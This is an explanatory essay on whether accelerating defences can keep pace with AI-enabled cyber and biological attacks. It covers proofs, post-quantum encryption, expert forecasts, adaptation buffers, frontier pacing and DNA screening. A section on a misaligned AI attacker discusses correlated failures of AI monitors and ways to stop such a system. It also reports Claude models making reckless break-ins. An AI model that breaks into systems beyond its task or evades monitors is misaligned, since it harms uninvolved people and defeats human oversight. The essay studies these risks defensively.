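A British plan would use AI agents to defend government and important industries. One proposal is to block known malicious web addresses across the country. This could protect firms that never install the latest patch, but the project is at an early stage, and its planners expect serious difficulties.

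### Proving that flaws are absent

Formal verification, like a memory-safe language, can rule out a whole class of flaws. Engineers state in precise logic what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the code complies. The proof can cover every permitted input, which testing usually cannot. For example, a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

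Experts needed 20 person-years to write the proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work.

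Attackers cannot find a flaw that a proof has ruled out, however hard they search. Many programs use the same libraries, so a proof about one library can protect a great deal of software.

But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. One of the October results shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, but it applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. The seL4 proof was much broader because it showed that the kernel meets its specification. The amounts of labour behind the two proofs are therefore not directly comparable. Attackers can also turn to software without proofs, and the 123 libraries are few compared with the 680 open-source projects in which Anthropic has reported flaws.

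### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

Governments have also begun to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone can break it. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one, but the US standards agency began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first standards for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist such computers, in 2024. By October 2025 post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the human web traffic handled by Cloudflare, a large internet company.

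The early start matters because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption fails. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple rule. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. There is a problem if

x + y > z

If medical records must stay secret for ten years and a hospital needs five years to switch to new encryption, the old encryption must last at least 15 years. If it lasts only eight, an attacker could read the last records sent under it seven years too early. Switching within one year would reduce this to three years.

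In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved up their switch to post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. A few days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

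The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which governments had prepared against quantum computers. A replacement was therefore ready when AI produced a different threat. Without those years of preparation, defenders would have had to design, test and agree on new standards before starting to switch.

This was partly luck, because AI might instead have found a weakness in the new standards, which researchers have had less time to attack than the old ones. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several years of public review, in about an hour on a single processor core. Many systems therefore combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

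## Expert forecasts and arguments about whether AI differs

Governments started work on post-quantum encryption before anyone could break the old methods, because they forecast that those methods might fail. Deciding how to prepare for AI-assisted pandemics also requires forecasts, because large biological attacks are too rare to show which defences work. Researchers have therefore asked experts for estimates.

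### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

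| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over ten years, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. The last row gives the forecast if companies keep their leading models closed and prevent users from getting around the safeguards, and major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk from AI.

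The survey measured what experts believed about safeguards. If screening software had a weakness they did not know about, their estimate would be too low, and the survey could not reveal the mistake. Wittmann and colleagues found such a weakness when they tested the software. The assumption about closed models is also doubtful, since the best open-weight models of 2026 were only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, though the gap in biology may be different.

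The experts also underestimated the pace of AI. Most expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025. Given that result, their answers, taken literally, implied a 1.5% risk for 2028.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that few forecasters drew that conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader outcome, which also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion, and the median forecast was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different panels, but people who say that a new ability would make a disaster five times as likely may not raise their estimate when the ability arrives.

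The same 77 people predicted the results of the 2025 trial that gave novices laboratory tasks with and without AI.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

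Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

Official forecasts about computer attacks are also hard to rely on. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that only highly capable states would use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. By December 2026 a commercial model had broken into a hardened test network for $168, although with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network. In *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two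 years. The agency had a reason to stress the danger because it was calling for more investment in security, but its earlier forecast may have understated the threat.

### The argument from history

Optimists often reason from the historical record instead:

1. Past technologies did not give attackers a lasting advantage.
2. Whatever prevented that in the past will continue to work when attackers have AI.
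3. So AI will not give attackers a lasting advantage either.

The first premise is more accurate for conquest than for destruction. In Europe, changes that favoured attackers often gave way to changes that favoured defenders within a century or two, which may help explain the flat long-run death rates that Tabarrok cites. But nuclear missiles have given attackers a lasting advantage in destruction. Nobody has ever had a defence that could stop a large attack with them, and cities have survived since the 1960s largely because governments feared retaliation.

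The second premise depends on what caused the stability. One plausible cause is that defenders adapt when they have a lot to lose. Suppose that $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. If the navy could protect each carrier for $200 million, it would do so, and the new weapon would cost it $200 million per ship rather than $10 billion. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, but bodyguards responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. This argument assumes that an affordable defence exists and that the defender survives long enough to adopt it.

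Ciaran Martin attributes the rough stability of cyberspace to fail-safes, the restraint of states, and the offsetting good that harmful code can usually do. But according to Computer Weekly, he believes AI calls both the restraint and the offsetting good into question. He expects the stability to last only with sustained effort and good policy.

### Attackers with nothing to defend

Tabarrok attributes stability to the fact that attackers also have to defend themselves, but a terrorist who expects to die does not. In the past, few such people had the skill to kill on a large scale. Suppose one person in ten million would carry out a mass-casualty attack if able to. Among 10,000 people with the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be ten. Defences would then have to make each attempt 10,000 times less likely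 to succeed to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI is often offence-dominant. They worry especially that it could help small groups make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They therefore propose keeping such abilities away from terrorists, as governments do with the materials for nuclear weapons, rather than relying on defenders to keep up. The record gives them some support, because even the fastest new vaccine took almost 11 months and many organisations take three months to patch flaws already under attack.

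Defenders have far more people and money than attackers. Lohn lists nine arguments that researchers have made for a defensive advantage in computer security, and one is that defenders outnumber attackers. These resources help most when one defence works against many attackers. For example, cleaning the air costs the same whether one person or a thousand people try to spread a disease, whereas each additional missile requires another interceptor.

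It is also uncertain how far AI will spread the necessary skill. Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons, and the novices did poorly with the models of mid-2025, but these failures offer little reassurance about attackers with stronger models.

### An advantage that lasts only months

Even if defenders always catch up eventually, an attacker may win before they do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Spanish. A temporary advantage can also make an attack more likely, because the attacker will lose it by waiting.

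The best reply is that defenders can have the temporary advantage if AI companies give them strong models first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. How much this helps depends on whether they can put their defences in place before attackers get similar models.

| Time needed to put the defence in place | Result if defenders have a five-month lead |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Ready two months early |
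| 11 months | Exposed for six months |
| 24 months | Exposed for 19 months |

Five months may therefore be enough for a firm that installs updates promptly, but not for a hospital that has to replace old equipment. A vaccine developed as quickly as those for COVID-19 would also arrive too late.

Attackers sometimes miss opportunities, as Germany seems to have done in 1940 when it stopped focusing its bombing on British airfields too early. But defenders would be unwise to count on such mistakes from an attacker that can use AI to help assess the results of its attacks.

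### Human organisations and machine speed

People also take time to approve and test a defence. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, released in 2001, because it depends on old software that nobody has updated. Ellis writes that an attacker with AI can meanwhile build, test and launch attacks on tens of thousands of targets without asking a committee.

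In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, the agency's Dave Chismon makes a more detailed case that AI favours attackers. Attackers get a clear signal of success when they break into a system or their malware contacts them, and automated tools work well with such signals. Chismon writes that defence "doesn't always have a clear success state", because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder.

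Mistakes are also worse for defenders than for attackers. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business from working. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

This depends heavily on the action. If an AI system disconnects a machine whenever it suspects an intruder, and only one alarm in a hundred is real, it will disconnect machines needlessly 99 times for each real intruder it detects.

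| | Office laptop | Hospital's main server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each false alarm | $50 | $100,000 |
| Cost of 99 false alarms | $4,950 | $9.9 million |
| Loss prevented by the one correct alarm | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Net result | Gain of $15,050 | Loss of $4.9 million |

The same detector is worth automating for laptops but not for the server. Chismon takes a similar approach. According to Alexander Martin, the NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Organisations could start by having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts. Chismon says making autonomous defence safe is still unsolved, so organisations should keep improving their security by traditional means in the meantime.

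His argument is stronger for defending live networks than for writing software. Developers can test a patch on a copy of the program to see whether it blocks a known attack and leaves everything else working. Similarly, a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof. This feedback is about as clear as what an attacker gets, which may partly explain why AI has made rapid progress at writing patches and proofs.

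Attacks also spread faster than people could respond long before modern AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers in 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and computers that had it were safe from that method of attack however fast WannaCry spread, because the defence was already in place.

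AI may leave less time to install such defences, but it may also shorten delays in patching. Testing and installation often take most of the time, and Lohn expects AI to help test patches as well as write them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* discusses using AI to strengthen systems before an attack and to detect threats. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes tests of leading models in government cyber defence. People will still have to decide when a hospital or an airport can take a system offline.

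### Where AI helps each side

Lohn's analysis is broader than Chismon's. He collected nine existing arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, along with 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He then asked how AI might affect each and identified 44 possible effects, some of the main ones working in opposite directions.

| Area | How AI could help defenders | How AI could help attackers |
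|---|---|---|
| Software | Rewrites insecure code | Adds more code, and more complex code, to protect |
| Flaws | Finds them and speeds up patches | Exploits flaws that are hard to patch |
| Skills | Gives small organisations expert help | Gives more attackers expert skills |
| People | Replaces staff whom attackers can deceive | Introduces AI components that attackers can manipulate |
| Recovery | Explains complicated systems | Leaves nobody able to run systems by hand |

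Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. He did not try to weigh the arguments against each other, and he calls his assessments preliminary. The table shows where AI might have an effect, but not how large that effect will be.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, says in its summary of his report that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if AI can reliably do the work that overloads them and if they can keep up with faster discovery of flaws and attack methods. CSET calls this outcome "far from guaranteed".

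The condition about reliability fits Chismon's argument. An attacker who can keep trying may benefit from AI sooner than a defender who needs it to work almost every time, so AI could favour attackers for a while. More reliable AI might then help defenders more than attackers, even if both have it.

Lohn's conclusion is compatible with a narrower version of the offence-dominance claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because AI could reduce ordinary computer crime and still make a rare disaster more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with catastrophic attacks by terrorists, who need to succeed only once, while Lohn considers attackers ranging from teenage hackers to spies.

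### A misaligned AI as the attacker

In the arguments so far, the attackers are people. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might itself attack. The argument from history is much weaker in that case because no past weapon had goals of its own.

Unlike humans, an AI system does not depend on food, air or a working body, so it could threaten things that people need without endangering itself. States usually copy each other's weapons, but people might not understand an AI system's inventions in time to copy them. Early access to AI also offers less protection, since a company that builds a dangerous system is exposed to it first.

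An AI system can also do harm without any hostile aim. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026) that AI systems are learning to exploit loopholes in everything from software to tax law, and that the greatest danger may come from machines doing exactly what people ask. Anthropic disclosed a limited example in 2026, when it reported reckless break-ins by Claude models. The break-ins are evidence that AI can attack people nobody meant to harm, but not that it would try to take power.

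Defenders would probably rely on AI to detect and stop a misaligned system, and their AI might have the same faults. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss only 1% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Lohn warns that a weakness in one widely used defensive system could expose many organisations at once.

He suggests developers could make an AI system vary its methods. This might prevent the same coding mistake from appearing everywhere, but would not help if the system had the wrong goals. Monitors from different companies would probably be more independent, although similar training could still give them similar faults.

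A misaligned AI system would still have to defend the chips and electricity it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The same weakness could help people stop a misaligned system that runs in a few known places and depends on people to maintain its equipment. It would help much less if the system had spread widely or no longer needed human labour.

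Some defences would also work without a trustworthy AI system to operate them. Lohn points out that even a superintelligent attacker could not directly break software that engineers had formally proved secure. It would have to attack something the proof relies on, such as the hardware, so defenders would have less to protect.

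## Conditions under which defensive acceleration could work for advanced AI

AI will probably help defenders in some areas and attackers in others, so a government that wants to speed up defences has to choose which ones to fund. The record suggests seven conditions to check first. They come from a small number of cases, so they work better as a checklist than as a formula.

### Seven conditions

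1. Defenders can cover nearly the whole attack surface. A good sign is that they find fewer new weaknesses for the same effort, and that attacks succeed less often even when attackers spend more.
2. Defences come into use about as fast as people invent them. For software, this means that most owners install a fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw.
3. Defenders have enough lead time. Their head start has to last longer than it takes to protect the slowest organisations that matter, such as hospitals with old equipment.
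4. The work helps defence more than offence. To check this, somebody has to measure both attack and defence with and without the new tool, and find that a successful attack costs more with it.
5. Attackers cannot cheaply go around the defence. Their next-best method should achieve much less for the same money.
6. Somebody has the power and the incentive to protect people who will not pay for protection. This could be a government, or a company that can update millions of devices and would lose customers by failing to.
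7. Society can survive the attacks that still succeed. After the worst plausible attack, people must be able to recover and improve their defences before the next one.

The less survivable a successful attack is, the more strictly the other conditions apply. A defense that stops 99% of attacks would be excellent against credit card theft but terrible against attempts to start a pandemic, where a single success could be catastrophic.

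### Five defences compared

The table applies the conditions to five defences. A question mark means the evidence for an entry is weak. The entries for missile defence assume a large nuclear attack, and those for vaccines assume a new disease or one an attacker has chosen.

| Condition | Radar in 1940 | Missile defence | Vaccines | Memory-safe languages | AI flaw-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
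| Covers the attack surface | Partly | No | One disease at a time | Yes, for one class of flaw | Unknown |
| Comes into use quickly | Yes | No? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Enough lead time | Yes | No? | No | Yes? | Partly? |
| Helps defence more | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Hard to go around | Partly | No | No? | Partly | No |
| Protects those who won't pay | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
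| Failures are survivable | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |

None of the five cases clearly meets every condition. Radar comes closest, and its gaps were tolerable because Britain could survive the raids that got through. Missile defence fails the survivability condition and most of the others.

Contests between AI attackers and defenders with growing budgets could replace both of the unknowns for AI flaw-finding with measurements.

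### Adaptation buffers

A dangerous AI ability usually appears first in a few expensive closed models and later in models that anyone can download. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should concentrate on using this time well instead of trying to permanently prevent the ability from spreading.

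Toner's argument rests on how quickly the cost of matching any fixed level of AI ability falls, even though each year's best model costs more to train than the last. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. If the cost fell tenfold each year, an ability that cost $100 million to produce would cost $10,000 four years later.

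To last, a ban would therefore have to cover more people and smaller machines every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough to make one and every large landowner is under suspicion.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, and forecasters can give earlier warning so that preparations start sooner. Giving defenders early access to a closed model, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, helps them get more done before the buffer ends but does not lengthen it.

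Some developers of open models have accepted delays. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the gap between open and closed models on hacking tasks has shrunk to between four and seven months, and copying may be one reason. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US government adviser accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, selling access to a closed model shortens the gap even if the company guards the weights perfectly.

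Forecasts can also be premature. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit to novices. Acting on the warning would still have been sensible, because many of the preparations she lists, such as stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring, also help in natural outbreaks.

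Many of these preparations do not involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. Toner's list includes training the operators of power grids and other essential services, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Recovery plans are among the few policies that directly make failures easier to survive.

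Toner does not claim that adaptation will always be enough. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats might also arrive within a year or two of each other. She is also much less hopeful about adapting to a misaligned AI system.

### Lead time and deployment time: an illustrative example

Suppose a closed model can find a dangerous kind of flaw six months before any open model can. Defenders with early access take two months to find the flaws and write the fixes, which leaves four months for installation. If 30% of the organisations still exposed install the fixes each month, 0.7⁴, or 24%, will still be exposed when attackers catch up.

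The table shows how that share would change under different policies. The last column shows the case where a tenth of organisations never install the fix. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Share exposed | Share exposed if 10% never update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 32% |
| Fixes ready one month sooner | 17% | 25% |
| Two more months of lead time | 12% | 21% |
| Half of exposed organisations update each month | 6% | 16% |
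| Two more months and the faster updates | 2% | 11% |

In this example, faster installation helps more than a longer head start, but neither protects the organisations that never update. The last column can fall below 10% only if someone else updates those organisations' systems or makes them do it.

A longer head start helps even less when equipment is slow to replace. If only 5% of exposed organisations upgrade each month, 81% are still exposed after four months and 74% after six. These organisations would need years of warning, or a defence that someone else can put in front of the old equipment.

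### Waiting before AI helps build the next AI

Companies can also give defenders time by slowing the arrival of new abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also bar companies from training or using more capable models without matching safety improvements.

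The most novel part of the plan is that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei worries that AI that improves AI could set off a cycle too fast for anyone to control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During that time it may still use the new model for safety and security work, according to *AI*, a commentary on the plan (Parekh, 2026).

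That exemption makes the wait an unusually direct form of differential technology development, since defensive work gets the new model first. But it requires distinguishing defensive research from other research, and some projects may be both. Training a model to find flaws in Anthropic's own software, for example, may also make it better at programming and hacking.

The wait might not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to an existing model of how quickly AI could automate its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Although the wait would apply to every major new model, the total delay is only two or three times the length of a single wait because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly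 weaker.

The result depends on that speculative model of AI progress, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that the wait would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped pacing could provide. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about Anthropic's 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the plan to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

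A four-month delay could still help defenders who can act within that time, though whether they get the full benefit depends on who else slows down. If the leading companies wait and the developers of open models do not, dangerous abilities arrive later, but the gap between closed and open models shrinks. Defenders would then have more time to prepare before the newest models exist, and less time to use those models before open ones catch up.

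Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it did this mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Keeping a head start requires securing the weights, because a thief who copies the model eliminates the lead at once.

### Removing hacking knowledge from an open model

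Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The company had noticed that its models became better at hacking as training went on, though it had not set out to teach them this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the training exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

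Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
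| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and removing the security data reduced that gain by only a sixth. With that data removed, an attacker with ten suitable flaws could expect to exploit eight of them instead of nine. General programming skill probably accounts for most of the remaining gain, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill without ruining the product.

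Moonshot says it aims only to keep open models from extending what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's model already scored higher on the same test, so the release may have given attackers little they did not already have. For the same reason, one developer's restraint achieves little when another has published a stronger model.

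Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting small teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. That may be true, but its published comparison covers only attack. If the removal weakened the model's ability to find and fix flaws as much as its ability to exploit them, defenders may have gained nothing relative to attackers.

Moonshot produced these results on its own test. Still, few developers publish such a comparison, and regulators could reasonably ask others to do so. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A capable user might train some of the missing skill back in, so data removal may at best delay attackers a little.

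### Mandatory screening of DNA orders

Screening DNA orders has a better chance of closing off an attacker's alternatives, but only if nearly every seller does it. Suppose 80% of companies screen their orders and their software catches 97% of dangerous ones. An attacker who chooses a company at random gets caught 78% of the time, but one who finds out which companies don't screen never gets caught. Improving the software from 97% to 99% would make no difference to him, while a law requiring the other 20% of companies to screen would.

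Such a law would also help the companies that already screen orders. Screening costs money and annoys legitimate customers, so companies that skip it can win business with lower prices and faster delivery. The law would remove that advantage by requiring every company to screen.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took a weaker approach. It directed government agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy from companies that screen. This put commercial pressure on sellers to screen, but an attacker spending his own money could still buy from one that didn't. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

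An attacker could get around even a strict national law by ordering from another country, splitting a sequence among several companies, or making the DNA themselves on a desktop machine. A good law would cover the machines as well as the companies, let sellers compare suspicious orders, and have inspectors place disguised test orders to see which sellers catch them. Screening costs far less than a pandemic, so it is worth requiring even if it stops only the less skilled attackers.

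### Paying for shared defences

Many useful defences have no obvious buyer. Suppose that repairing a widely used program would cost $10 million and save each of 1,000 firms $50,000. The repair is worth $50 million in total, but no single firm would pay for it. Governments can fund such work directly. In software, they should probably spend more on repairing flaws than on finding them, because maintainers already have more bug reports than they can handle.

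Governments may not know which small projects matter, and Buterin distrusts leaving the choice to them. In *d/acc* he discusses several ways to spread the decision among more people. One is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations. In its basic form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of what each person gives:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under the formula, a project gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. This rewards wide support, but Buterin accepts the criticism that it can become a popularity contest. Visible apps attract donors, while an obscure component that thousands of programs rely on may get nothing, even though it may need protection most.

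In his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a particular program and by how much. He thinks people answer these better than questions about a project's value to humanity. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Competing AI models then estimate the answers for all the other components, and the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

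This might help find neglected software. It seems less suitable for a vaccine factory, which needs a large buyer that will keep its promises for years.

### Does acceleration need anything else?

Some people think speeding up defence is mostly enough. They can point to Tabarrok's argument that the offence–defence balance rarely changes, and to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which accepts that people will misuse AI but warns that strict controls are very expensive. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, the controls were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas running a small AI model requires nothing so easy to track.

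This position is strongest for ordinary computer crime. Attacks are frequent enough for defenders to learn from them, and most victims recover. The position is much weaker for a pandemic that spreads before anyone has a vaccine, because defenders may not get a second chance.

Buterin wants to speed up defence but would add legal liability, and possibly a means of pausing AI development. He thinks liability fits users of AI best, since they decide what to do with it, but many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He would therefore also hold companies liable if they develop AI models or offer them as a service. More unusually, he would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over and uses to cause catastrophic harm.

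Making firms liable for the whole loss from a break-in might lead them to buy better security. Suppose a break-in costs a firm $50,000 and costs other people $950,000. Better security would cost the firm $10,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a break-in from 6% to 1%. This would reduce the firm's own expected losses by only $2,500 a year, so the firm would not buy it. If the firm were liable for the whole loss, its expected losses would fall by $50,000 a year, and it would buy the security.

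But a small firm that cannot pay $950,000 has less to fear from a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would require better security or charge more without it. No insurer could cover a disaster that kills millions, though, and courts would struggle to trace an attack through thousands of hijacked machines. Liability is therefore better for raising everyday security than for preventing the worst attacks.

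Buterin would go further if he were convinced that liability was not enough. He suggests building the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that stops it working unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. The approval would cover every device or none, so governments would find it hard to exempt their own armed forces.

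This would impose little burden until someone used it, and it would not affect home computers. But governments would have to agree to the chips well in advance, and hardware built before then would keep running. A pause that deep would also take AI tools away from many defenders, so it would help most with defences that need people and factories more than computing power.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because he expects that anything possible on a supercomputer today will be possible on a laptop within about five years. They are meant to give people time to develop permanent defences.

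Others think dangerous capabilities must also be restricted. To keep them from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. Toner's point about falling costs is a serious objection to permanent controls, but a much weaker one to a delay of a year or two, which she supports.

Restriction also looks more practical when it targets the most advanced AI of the day rather than a fixed level of ability. Toner notes that training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Governments can realistically track purchases on that scale, though they could never find every small collection of chips. The nuclear comparison therefore works better for slowing the development of superintelligence than for keeping today's hacking tools away from criminals.

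People who favour restriction disagree about how much is needed. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he would rather block models that lack matching safeguards than limit the computing power used for research. Blocking gives companies a reason to make their models safer, because they must do so to get permission to continue.

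Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small will take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that America's lead over China is far too short for the United States to slow down that much alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing.

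Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how long safety work will take, and the cases of defence against human attackers can't settle that. The evidence on deployment is more useful for misuse. If defenders can finish within a few months, early access and a short delay may be enough. If they need years and a single failure could kill millions, acceleration alone leaves a long period of danger, and the case for restricting the capability in the meantime is much stronger.
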